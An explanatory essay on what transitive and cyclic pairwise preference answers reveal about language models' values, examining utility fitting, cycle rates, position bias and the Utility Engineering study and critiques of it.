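# What transitive and cyclic pairwise answers show about a language model's values

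## The two inferences and the terms they use

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers study the values of such models with a method that economists and psychologists have long used on people. They describe two outcomes, ask the model which one it prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. Each reply is called a pairwise answer. Answers are transitive if a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. If it picks C over A instead, the three answers form a cycle. Large models' answers are nearly always transitive, so they come close to a consistent ranking.

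People have drawn two different conclusions from such results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took larger models' greater consistency as a sign that "value systems emerge in LLMs [large language models] in a meaningful sense". The strong form of this conclusion is that the model contains a represented utility, a quantity that stands for how good an option is and that the model uses when it chooses.

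The other conclusion, drawn from cyclic answers, is that a model is an unstable agent on which nobody should rely. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more cycles than chance variation around one ranking could explain. They proposed treating a model as a collection of perspectives rather than "a single agent with stable preferences". Their proposal is close to the conclusion that the model is unreliable, but does not go as far. In a footnote, they restrict their talk of preferences to behaviour that looks *as if* orderings had generated it, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

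People can draw both conclusions from the same data, because a model whose answers form cycles in a few of every thousand triples has an almost perfect ranking but still has cycles. Judging either inference requires knowing how a model produces an answer, what a ranking does and does not imply, and how many cycles to expect from chance.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Software converts them into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. When the question ends with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B", nearly everything of interest lies in the probabilities of two tokens. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by d,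 and the other tokens are negligible, then

P("A") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that controls how much chance enters the draw. Suppose d is 1. At temperature 1 the model replies "A" about 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. So a researcher can make answers look perfectly steady by turning the temperature down, although the model calculates exactly the same logits as before. An alternative is to skip the draw and look at the probabilities themselves. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes this route: a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards the one it sees first, should put half of the probability on each label, and the logits show directly whether it does. (Models that write out a line of reasoning before they answer are harder to treat this way, because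 the final probabilities then depend on the reasoning they happened to produce.)

Researchers usually put each question in a separate conversation, so the model cannot keep its answers consistent by remembering earlier ones, as a person filling in a questionnaire might. The conversations share the wording of the options and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Transitive answers from a model are therefore somewhat more informative than transitive answers from a person with a good memory, but they don't show what kind of calculation the weights carry out. A network that scored each option separately and then compared the scores would produce no cycles except by chance, while one that treated each pair as a fresh problem might or might not produce them.

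Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network calculates and passes to the next as the model turns incoming text into logits. They change with the text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed. Anyone with access to the inside of a model can record them. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some quantity from the activations. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations and checks whether the output changes.

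### Rankings and utility functions

Decision theorists describe a chooser by a preference relation, which specifies, for pairs of options x and y, whether x is at least as good as y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard terms. The chooser strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. The relation is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

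Questionnaires for language models mostly force a choice, without allowing answers like "equally good" or "I cannot say". The results therefore include an answer for every pair the researcher asked about, but this completeness comes from the question format and is not a finding about the model.

A utility function assigns a number U(x) to each option x so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the chooser strictly prefers x to y. When there are finitely many options, every complete and transitive preference relation has a utility function.

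Let U(x) be the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so U(x) is no smaller than U(y). If the preference is strict, U(x) also includes x, which U(y) does not, because x is at least as good as itself and y is not at least as good as x. So U(x) is greater than U(y). Conversely, suppose U(x) is greater than U(y). Then y cannot be at least as good as x, since that would make U(y) no smaller than U(x). By completeness, x must be strictly preferred to y.

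The theorem fails as soon as strict preferences contain a cycle, because no three numbers satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

The counting argument above shows that every complete and transitive relation on a finite set has a utility function. One sentence in the encyclopedia entry may confuse a reader who checks this, because it states that some of these relations have none and refers to an example by the economist Gérard Debreu. Debreu's example needs a continuum of options.

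Two features of the proof matter for language models. First, the numbers are arbitrary apart from their order, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 900, 2, 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such ordinal representations as "just a convenient tool" that carries no information beyond the ranking. Second, the proof applies wherever the ranking came from. A ten-line program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet gives complete and transitive answers, so it has a utility function, but no one would expect to find a quantity inside the program that represents how good each option is.

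Models do not always give the same answer twice, so a test needs a rule for when variable answers count as following an order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral principles it is worse to violate. It counts the answers as fitting a ranking of the seven principles if, for every pair, the model's answer agrees with the ranking with probability at least λ. In the weakest version λ is one half, so a model can contradict its ranking almost half the time and still count as having one. By the theorem, any such ranking has a utility function. What it means to say that a model has "ordered values" therefore depends a good deal on the choice of λ.

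### Five claims

An everyday example makes it easier to see the difference between a ranking in the answers and a utility inside the model. A researcher shows a man pairs of dishes from the canteen where he eats every day. The man picks soup over pasta, pasta over salad, and soup over salad. One can make the same five claims about him and about a language model.

1. The answers are ordered. His choices contain no cycle, which anyone can check by going through the record.
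2. A utility function describes them. Soup gets 3, pasta 2 and salad 1. If he has answered every pair and never wavers, this adds nothing to the claim of order, as the theorem shows. It adds something once his answers vary or some pairs are missing, because the numbers then have to predict how often he picks soup, or what he will pick from a pair he has not yet seen.
3. The utilities can be read from the activations. For the man, imagine a brain scan that reveals each dish's number while he reads its name. This adds that information about the ranking is present inside him. The scan might still be picking up something that merely goes along with the ranking, such as how filling a dish is.
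4. The model uses that quantity to choose. If the researcher could raise the reading for salad and the man then took the salad, the signal would be doing some work. Without such a test he might be choosing by the price list while the signal sits idle.
5. The same quantity guides conduct outside the questionnaire. When he shops for himself, with nobody asking, he buys soup and will walk further to get it. He might instead have been giving the researcher the answers of a sensible eater and be living on crisps.

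Fitted utilities are numbers that a researcher estimates from answers, as in claim 2. The term implies nothing about the inside of the model. A model has a represented utility only if claims 3 and 4 are both true. Anyone who infers a represented utility from transitive answers alone jumps from claim 1 to claim 4, and people discussing what a model will *do* often jump to claim 5 as well. Mazeika and colleagues did not rely on transitivity alone, since they also trained probes and compared the fitted utilities with free-form replies.

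Answers that support claim 2 may not support claim 5. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' answers about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the answers not used in the fitting, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and topic. This strongly supports claim 2, but the same preferences failed to act as incentives in the paper's behavioural experiments.

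### How many cycles chance produces

A triad, or set of three options, contains three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are eight possible results. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) points out that six of these are rankings, in which one option wins twice, another once and the last never. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, in which each option wins once. If every answer is a fair coin flip, all eight results are equally likely, so 25% of triads come out cyclic. A model that always replied "A" would also produce about 25% cyclic triads if the researcher randomly chose which option in each pair to label "A", because its answers would not depend on the options' content.

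Counting cyclic triads is enough to detect longer cycles. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that if every pair has a strict answer, any cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it chooses C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it chooses A over C, then A, C and D do.

With many options, 25% is also close to the maximum possible share of cyclic triads. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* that up to half of all triads can be cyclic with five options, but that this maximum falls towards one quarter as the number of options grows and is about 25.2% with 500 options. On a large questionnaire, a model with 12% cyclic triads is therefore about halfway to the maximum, and calling it 88% consistent would be misleading.

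Cycles also arise when a chooser has a single fixed ranking but doesn't always follow it. Suppose the chooser follows the ranking with probability p on each pair, independently, and goes against it otherwise. Three options can form a cycle in two directions. One requires a single answer against the ranking and has probability p²(1−p), and the other requires two and has probability p(1−p)², so the total probability of a cycle is p(1−p). A chooser who follows the ranking 90% of the time produces cycles in 9% of triads. One who follows it 60% of the time produces them in 24%, which is hardly distinguishable from the 25% produced by coin flips, even though the chooser has a ranking. A rate below 1%, which Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models, corresponds to following the ranking about 99% of the time. The calculation is crude, since real choosers err more on close pairs than on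 distant ones, but it shows that any chooser with a ranking and a little noise will probably produce a few cycles.

### What "unstable" can mean

The word covers at least four different failings, and the test for each is different.

A language model's answers vary between samples, so a researcher who asks exactly the same question in a new conversation may get a different reply. Some of this variation comes from the sampling temperature. Maas and colleagues call a choice stable if the judge repeats it on every trial, as anyone would when asked whether murder or driving through a red light is the more serious crime. They argue that a cycle among stable choices is more likely to be genuine than a cycle among choices that change between trials.

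Answers may also change with irrelevant details of the prompt, such as the order of the options, their labels or the phrasing of the question. A model can give the same answer every time to one version of a question and the opposite answer every time to another. Separating this effect from variation between samples requires testing several versions of a question and sampling each one repeatedly. Chawla and colleagues did this, putting each pair to their models in four wordings and in both orders.

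A third meaning is that someone could exploit the chooser with a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that together leave it with a sure loss. Cyclic preferences are the classic source of this vulnerability, but only if the chooser will pay for each swap.

Finally, an agent may fail to keep to a goal over time. It may drift from one task to another, or drop an aim when circumstances change slightly. People who worry about relying on an AI system for long pieces of work probably have this failure in mind, and it is the furthest from what a questionnaire of isolated pairs measures.

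A cycle does not by itself establish any of the four. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate this for variation between samples with two imaginary methods. One shuffles the options at random on each run and answers every question according to that shuffle, so its answers are transitive within a run but unrelated from one run to the next. The other returns the same overall ranking on every run, such as alphabetical order, however many cycles its pairwise answers contain.

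They found a milder version of the same split in real models. Three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, compared homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. When the researchers built each ranking twice from different samples of pairs, Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four datasets, but Qwen also had the most cycles on three of them. Either model could therefore be called the more "stable" of the two, depending on whether the word means having fewer cycles or producing more repeatable rankings. Neither measurement shows whether a model would stay with a goal through a week of work.

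## Collecting pairwise answers and fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues claim that value systems emerge in large models, based on the answers to one long questionnaire. They asked 23 models to choose between short descriptions of 500 outcomes, two at a time. Eighteen of the models have openly available weights, and the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are proprietary. In some outcomes, the model itself gets something ("You receive a kayak") or does something, such as spending six hours helping an author with a novel. Others are events in the world, from a 10% fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact, and a few concern the standing of AI systems.

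### The questions

The prompt presents the two options as "observations about the state of the world", asks which implied state the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". Because the options are observations, the model has to assume what the rest of the world is like. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation in the version of the paper published later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their example is a model that already believes a cure for cancer exists and therefore sees little value in news of one. The problem also arises within a single model's answers, because news that doctors have saved a patient implies that the patient was in danger.

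The researchers present each pair of outcomes, x and y, to the model 20 times at temperature 1, ten times with x as option A and ten with y as option A. If the model picks x in 17 of the 20 answers, they record an 85% preference for x.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a complete survey would take almost 2.5 million answers from each model. Mazeika and colleagues instead used an algorithm to choose 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. The algorithm starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome is compared with two others, and fits provisional utilities to the answers. It then looks for new pairs whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, asks about up to 500 of them, and fits the utilities again. It favors close pairs because their answers are harder to predict. For example, a model's choice between a kayak and a horse is harder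 to predict than its choice between less poverty and an asteroid impact. Each outcome ends up in about 36 comparisons. The researchers report that this method gives more accurate utilities than the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

### From answers to fitted utilities

A ranking alone cannot account for an 85% preference. Researchers therefore use a random utility model, in which each option has a score that varies by chance from one choice to the next, and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher score at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which each option's score comes from its own normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, so

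P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a horse has mean utility 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, and a kayak has mean utility 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference between the means is 1, and the variances, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. Dividing the difference by the square root of that sum gives 1. Φ(1) is 0.841, so the model should pick the horse about 84% of the time, or in about 17 answers out of 20. Fitting reverses this calculation. A computer adjusts all 500 means and 500 standard deviations until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the recorded ones.

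The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single number s and makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two of them:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form as the one that turns two logits into a probability. A network that calculated a score for each option and used the difference between the scores as its logit gap would follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly at temperature 1. A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and the horse's 84% corresponds to a difference of about 1.67.

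The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than the Thurstonian model. If a language model picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that it picks x over z 88% of the time, because the odds multiply. The Thurstonian model allows more patterns, because a large σ (for a vaguely worded outcome, say) moves all of that outcome's comparisons closer to 50%. For example, if three options have means 2, 1 and 0 and variances 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, the top option beats the middle one 84% of the time, the middle one beats the bottom one 63% of the time, and the top one beats the bottom one only 75% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these three percentages, because the top option would have to beat the bottom one more than 84% of the time.

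In both models, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean or score. The predicted majority choices therefore always form a ranking, even when the actual answers do not. The fitted numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean changes no probability, and neither does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. A fitted utility of −0.5 therefore shows only that an outcome ranks below others on the list, not that the language model dislikes it.

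### Cycles, fit and robustness

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how often each model's answers formed a cycle by sampling random sets of three options. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and dropped below 1% for the largest. Held-out accuracy, the share of answers not used in fitting that the fitted utilities predict correctly, also improved. Across models, it had a correlation of about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that the team uses as its measure of scale.

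A model that cannot reliably match a letter to the right option will do badly on MMLU and will also give inconsistent answers to pairwise preference questions. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect models getting better at handling lettered options rather than their values becoming more coherent.

The NeurIPS version kept the abstract and main findings but added several useful details, including a comparison with an imaginary model that answers every question by flipping a coin. Utilities fitted to the coin flips predict 50.3% of held-out answers, against 92.0% for GPT-4o, so the method does not find a ranking where there is none. The new version also states that the held-out pairs are always random. Accuracy would be lower if the algorithm that selects pairs for fitting also chose the held-out pairs, because it is biased toward close calls.

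The comparison includes average confidence, which is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over pairs. It is 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin-flipper. The coin-flipper exceeds 50% only because 20 flips seldom split evenly, and on average the more frequent side gets 58.8% of them. On the team's chart of confidence by model, the baseline for random answers is therefore about 59%, not 50%.

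The added cycle figures are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues give the log probability of a cycle as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the coin-flipper, without stating the base of the logarithm. GPT-4o's figure means about 2.5% in base ten and 20% with natural logarithms. A rate of 20% would be hard to reconcile with 92% accuracy, so base ten is more likely, but 2.5% is still above the 1% the text reports for the largest models. The coin-flipper's figure is also too high in base ten, at 33%, because coin flips should produce cycles in 25% of triads. The treatment of ties may explain part of this. Until someone recomputes the rates from the raw answers, "a few per cent or less" is a safer summary for the best models than "below 1%".

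To test whether the utilities depend on superficial features of the prompt, the team repeated the survey with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after changing the prompts in five ways. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, introduced typing errors and changes to capitals, spacing and punctuation, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, while random utilities did not. Temperature made almost no difference to the mean utilities (correlations above 0.99). The utilities of seven outcomes also hardly changed as a model's context included more of a programming task.

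These results are good evidence, at least for two models from one developer, that the broad order of the outcomes comes from the model rather than from one particular prompt. Many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities could still switch order between prompts. Two sets of utilities that are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.98 put about 6% of pairs in opposite orders, which is nearly 8,000 pairs for 500 outcomes.

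The Center for AI Safety, where several of the paper's authors work, described models as "optimizing for internally learned values" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*. Cycle rates and held-out accuracy can show that a model's answers are orderly, but they cannot establish this further claim.

### How much disorder a 1% cycle rate allows

Five hundred outcomes form 500 × 499 × 498 / 6 = 20,708,500 triads. If 1% of them are cyclic, there are about 207,000 cycles, and the average outcome is in more than 1,200 of them.

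A few odd answers can produce this many cycles. If a ranking is perfect except for one reversed answer, between two outcomes k places apart, each of the k − 1 outcomes between them forms a cycle with the pair. The reversal creates no cycles if the two outcomes are neighbours, and 498 if they are the top and bottom of the ranking. Two outcomes picked at random are about 167 places apart on average, so about 1,250 scattered reversals, 1% of all pairs, are enough to produce 207,000 cycles.

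The reversals could be concentrated among outcomes that are close together in the ranking. A hypothetical chooser might have a fixed ranking of the 500 outcomes, always follow it when two outcomes are more than 42 places apart, and flip a coin for every closer pair. About 1% of this chooser's triads would be cyclic. The coin would decide 16% of all pairs and go against the ranking in half of them, so someone who knew the ranking perfectly would predict 92% of the answers. Those numbers are close to the ones reported for the largest models. A 1% cycle rate and 92% accuracy are therefore compatible with having no settled preference on about one pair in six, though the example doesn't show that GPT-4o works this way.

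How the researcher selects triads also affects the rate. A triad can show a cycle only if the model has answered all three of its pairs. If the 8,965 pairs were chosen at random, about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triads would meet this condition. The team's algorithm favours close calls, so its complete triads probably contain more near-ties than random triads would. Cycles occur among near-ties, so this would make the reported rate too high. But the fitting procedure has an optional last step that fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's own confident predictions. Those predictions always agree with a ranking, so including any of them in the count would make the rate too low. Both versions of the paper refer to an appendix for how triads were sampled, but the appendix does not describe it, so the direction of the error is unknown.

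The rate of cycles also depends on whether a researcher counts majority answers or works with probabilities. Cycles that come from noise around a fixed ranking disappear if the researcher asks each question often enough and takes the majority answer. Majority answers are therefore useful for testing whether a ranking lies behind the noise, while single answers are more relevant to someone who plans to ask the model each question once.

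Held-out accuracy also depends only on majorities. The team converts each recorded percentage into a verdict for x or y, then checks whether the outcome with the higher fitted mean won. A 55% preference counts as much as a unanimous one, and the 500 standard deviations are not used. High accuracy therefore supports the order of the means, but it does not test whether the Thurstonian model's predicted percentages are accurate, for example whether x is chosen about 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%.

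### Position bias or indifference

Language models often favour one position or label, and how researchers handle this order effect can completely change the results. For example, if a model answers "A" to every question, its cycle rate depends entirely on the researcher's method.

| How the researcher handles order | Cyclic triads for a model that always picks "A" |
|---|---|
| Asks each pair once, in random order | About 25% |
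| Asks each pair once, always putting the outcome that comes earlier in a list first | 0% |
| Asks in both orders, averages, and treats 50–50 as a tie | 0% |
| Asks in both orders, averages, and computes the chance of a cycle from the percentages | 25% |

If the two outcomes appear in random order, the answers are as random as coin flips. If their order follows a list, the model picks the earlier outcome every time, and its answers form a perfectly consistent ranking that copies the list. Averaging over both orders gives each outcome in a pair exactly 10 of the 20 answers, so every pair is a tie. All the fitted means are then equal, and the average confidence is 50%, lower than the coin-flipper's. Averaging is the best of these methods because it produces no false ranking and keeps a habit of choosing a particular letter from showing up as a preference about outcomes.

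On most pairs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the same outcome regardless of which is listed first. On the rest, GPT-4o usually answers "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answers "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, in which a model that has no preference but must choose gives a default answer.

They offer two pieces of evidence. First, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict held-out answers much better than utilities fitted without averaging. Second, they give an example in which GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It prefers $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000, whichever option is listed first. When the sum is $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders, as if the two were worth about the same.

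A fixed position bias would produce the same results. Let Δ be the difference between the model's scores for x and y, and let b be a constant push towards "A". The log-odds of replying "A" are Δ + b when x is option A, and −Δ + b when y is option A. The model therefore favours "A" in both orders when Δ is between −b and b, and favours the same outcome in both orders when Δ is outside that range. Δ falls on one side of the range for $1,000, on the other side for $10,000, and inside it for $3,000.

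This account also explains the better fit. After averaging, x wins more than half the answers exactly when Δ is positive, whatever the size of b, so averaging recovers the order of the scores. The effect goes in only one direction because b is constant. If scores are further apart in larger models, fewer pairs fall within the range, which would explain why the team found order effects to be rarer in those models.

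If the model answers "A" in both orders because it is indifferent, a recorded 50% is correct. If it does so because of a bias toward option A, it may still have a definite preference that the 50% hides. Averaging the two orders removes the direction of the bias, but it also shrinks every preference weaker than the bias. Suppose that Δ is 1 and b is 5. Without the bias, the model would pick x 73% of the time. With it, the model picks x 99.8% of the time when x is option A and 1.8% of the time when x is option B. The average is 51%, and 20 answers are too few to distinguish that from a tie.

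Researchers could separate the two accounts with open-weight models, whose logits they can read. Half the sum of the log-odds of "A" in the two orders equals b, and half the difference equals Δ. If the bias is fixed, b should be about the same for every pair. If "A" is a signal of indifference, b should be large when Δ is near zero and shrink as Δ moves away from zero.

Raising the sum of money in small steps would also help. Indifference is transitive, so a model that is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and between the car and $3,500, must also be indifferent between $3,000 and $3,500. If GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders at both sums but always prefers $3,500 to $3,000, then "A" cannot stand for the kind of indifference that a utility function requires. It could reflect a bias, or the model could have no settled way of comparing cars with money.

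The prompt can also offer a third reply, such as "equally good". A model that had been answering "A" when indifferent should switch to the new reply on only those pairs and show no order effect on the rest.

Neither version of the paper includes these tests. In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues add a paragraph arguing that a utility model can still suit preferences with order effects, because what matters is high accuracy once averaging has removed those effects. This fairly answers the objection that order effects rule out a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the tied pairs are real ties. A person using the language model will also ask a question only once, in one order, so the bias will remain in the answer.

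### Letting the model decline to choose

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) let GPT-4o answer neutrally on the most contentious topic in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and her colleagues asked the model to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, with three repetitions at temperature 1. One set of questions had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had a four-point scale without the midpoint, so the model had to lean one way.

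On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, and all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, as in the original study. Khan and colleagues concluded that such answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" rather than signs of stable preferences.

The experiment shows that any report of the forced ranking of nationalities should mention that GPT-4o declines to rank them when it can. It is less clear that the forced ranking is an artefact, because "No preference" may simply be the reply GPT-4o has learned to give to sensitive questions about nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright. The result also fits poorly with their account of indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent and expressed this by always favouring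 option A, the four-point scores would have cancelled out across the two directions and all the countries would have tied, but they did not. Either GPT-4o has slight leanings that do not show when it can abstain, or a model with no preference can still give forced answers that depend on the content, perhaps because of what it associates with each country's name.

Khan and colleagues note in a footnote that the two studies also measure the size of a preference differently. Khan and colleagues average ratings on a scale, while Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved and b is now the height of the curve. If two countries share the same a, an exchange rate of ten to one means that their curves differ in height by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. When the model's answers depend only weakly on the number of lives, a is small, so a slight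 preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. A ten-to-one rate and a rating of "somewhat prefer" may therefore describe much the same behaviour.

The NeurIPS version does not cite Khan and colleagues or add a neutral option. It keeps the exchange rates but moves them to an appendix. The most useful follow-up would offer "no preference" on the full list of 500 outcomes, where most pairs do not involve nationality. If GPT-4o then abstained mainly on pairs with similar fitted utilities, that would support the fitted ranking. If it abstained on most pairs, including those with very different fitted utilities, the ranking would depend heavily on the instruction to choose.

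Khan and colleagues ran broader tests with five models at temperature 0 and found far more sensitivity to format than *Utility Engineering* did. On 180 opinion-survey questions, they reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

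They also had the models judge pairs of job-application letters with the same content, rewritten in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side changed the outcome significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking for a few sentences of reasoning before the rating also changed the outcome significantly on three dimensions, but not the same three.

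Both sets of findings can be true. The letters in a pair differ only in tone, and neighbouring answers on an opinion scale are also similar, whereas the 500 outcomes range from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact. In a random utility model, a format change that shifts every score a little will reverse many choices between options with similar utilities, but almost none between options with very different utilities. The correlations in *Utility Engineering* depend mostly on pairs with very different utilities. A fairer comparison would count how many majority answers flip when the wording changes, separately for pairs with similar and very different fitted utilities.

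## What a good fit does and does not establish

The fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* predict 92% of GPT-4o's held-out answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe the meaning of such results in two ways. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, they call utilities "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold" and present the method as a test of whether any utility function fits a model's outputs, which is claim 2. Elsewhere they write that models form "internal structures through which they rank outcomes and make choices", which is claim 4. In the February 2025 version, they conclude that their findings suggest "the emergence of genuine internal utilities", but the NeurIPS version drops the word "genuine".

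A participant in *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction about future AI systems. Utility maximisation might be a good approximate description of a powerful agent, but that is different from saying the agent has an explicit utility function from the moment it is turned on.

### Why orderly answers suggest an inner quantity

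Ten options form 45 pairs. There are 2⁴⁵ ways to answer them, of which only 10! are consistent with a ranking, so a model that answered by independent coin flips would produce a perfect ranking about once in 9.7 million attempts. Large models' answers about 500 outcomes come close to forming a ranking, so something must connect those answers.

The source of the order must be something the separate conversations share, either the wording of the outcomes or the model's weights. The weights are the more likely source, since the broad order survived translation into six languages, at least in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The simplest proposal is that the network calculates one number for each outcome and compares the two numbers. This would explain why 500 fitted means predict answers left out of the fitting, and why the model's answers vary when two outcomes have close means but not when the means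 are far apart. An account that needed a separate explanation for each of the 124,750 pairs would be much more complicated.

Mazeika and colleagues use this argument against the view that models merely parrot biases from their training data. It works well against haphazard parroting. For other rivals, its force depends on how strongly each of them predicts orderly answers. If H is the hypothesis of a represented utility and R is a rival, Bayes' rule gives

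odds of H to R after the answers = odds before × P(answers given H) / P(answers given R).

When R predicts orderly answers as strongly as H does, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Suppose a reader starts with 20% on a represented utility, 50% on orderly rivals and 30% on answers with no structure. Orderly answers have a probability of 0.9 under the first two and 0.01 under the third. After seeing orderly answers, the reader should have about 28% on a represented utility, 71% on the orderly rivals and less than 1% on no structure. The represented utility gains only because the answers nearly rule out the third possibility. The starting figures are invented, and a reader who thinks the rivals far-fetched would reach different results.

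### Which city is larger?

A researcher could run the same survey on 500 cities, asking which of two has the larger population. A well-informed model would give almost perfectly transitive answers, because populations are numbers. The fitted means would follow population, or the model's impression of it, and the standard deviations would be large for cities that rarely appear in the model's training text. Held-out accuracy would be high. The researcher might also find an estimate of population in the activations, raise it for Madrid, and get the model to answer that Madrid is larger than Tokyo.

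Claims 1 and 2 would then be true of the cities, and close counterparts of claims 3 and 4 would be too, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers Tokyo to Madrid.

The mathematics is the same in both surveys, and only the meaning of the numbers differs. The fit can't reveal that meaning because it uses only which option won and how often. The word "prefer" in the prompt doesn't settle it either, because the prompt determines only what question the model receives. The network could answer "which would you prefer?" by estimating which outcome people would call better, much as it answers "which is larger?" by estimating a population.

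Conduct is a better guide to whether someone is expressing a preference or an estimate. A person who prefers less poverty will, other things being equal, choose the act that reduces it, but nobody tries to enlarge Tokyo because they think it is larger than Madrid. Claim 5 therefore matters a lot for telling the two apart, and the survey of 500 outcomes doesn't test it.

### What people say, and what they approve of

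A model learns from human writing which events people welcome and which they dread. It could answer the whole questionnaire by predicting what a typical person, or a typical AI assistant, would say. Most people rank a fall in poverty above a coffee mug and a coffee mug above an asteroid impact, so the predictions would be orderly too.

*Utility Engineering* reports that as models become more capable, their fitted utilities become more alike, even across model families. This fits the rival explanation well. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlapping pre-training data, the text from which models first learn to write. They add that the utilities have far more structure than simple biases, but a well-learned record of human opinion would also have plenty of structure. Still, the origin of the ranking does not settle whether the values are the model's own, since people also get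 most of their values from the society around them and those values are still theirs.

A researcher could test the rival explanation, that the model is only forecasting public opinion, by running the survey twice, once with "which would you prefer?" and once with "which would most people prefer?". If the explanation is right, the two rankings should match, including any mistakes the model makes about the public. A match would be only weak evidence for it, since a person with ordinary tastes would also give the same answers twice. A reliable difference would be stronger evidence against it. GPT-4o already ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which few people would do, though a fictional AI character might.

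A language model may still be repeating what people say when it compares outcomes that nobody has compared before, such as a kayak and a carbon tax. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a general form of the objection that novelty rules this out. They consider the view that language models are cultural technologies, like photocopiers or printing presses, and defend it up to a point, since even novel text may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. The difficulty they press concerns models that seem to introduce new names for new things.

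The answers might also reflect what people approve of. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and this training could produce a scale of how acceptable or how harmful an outcome sounds. If the model used that scale for every pair, the fit would be just as good, because researchers would fit the same numbers to the same answers whether they called them utilities or approval scores.

Testing this requires outcomes on which the scales disagree. For example:

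- A vaccination campaign saves 10,000 children and gives 40 of them a serious reaction, or a clinic buys new chairs. A scale of goodness favours the campaign, and a scale of harm favours the chairs.
- A scientist fakes data and by sheer luck this leads to a cure, or a scientist honestly reports a useless result. Goodness of outcome favours the cure, and approval probably favours the honest scientist.

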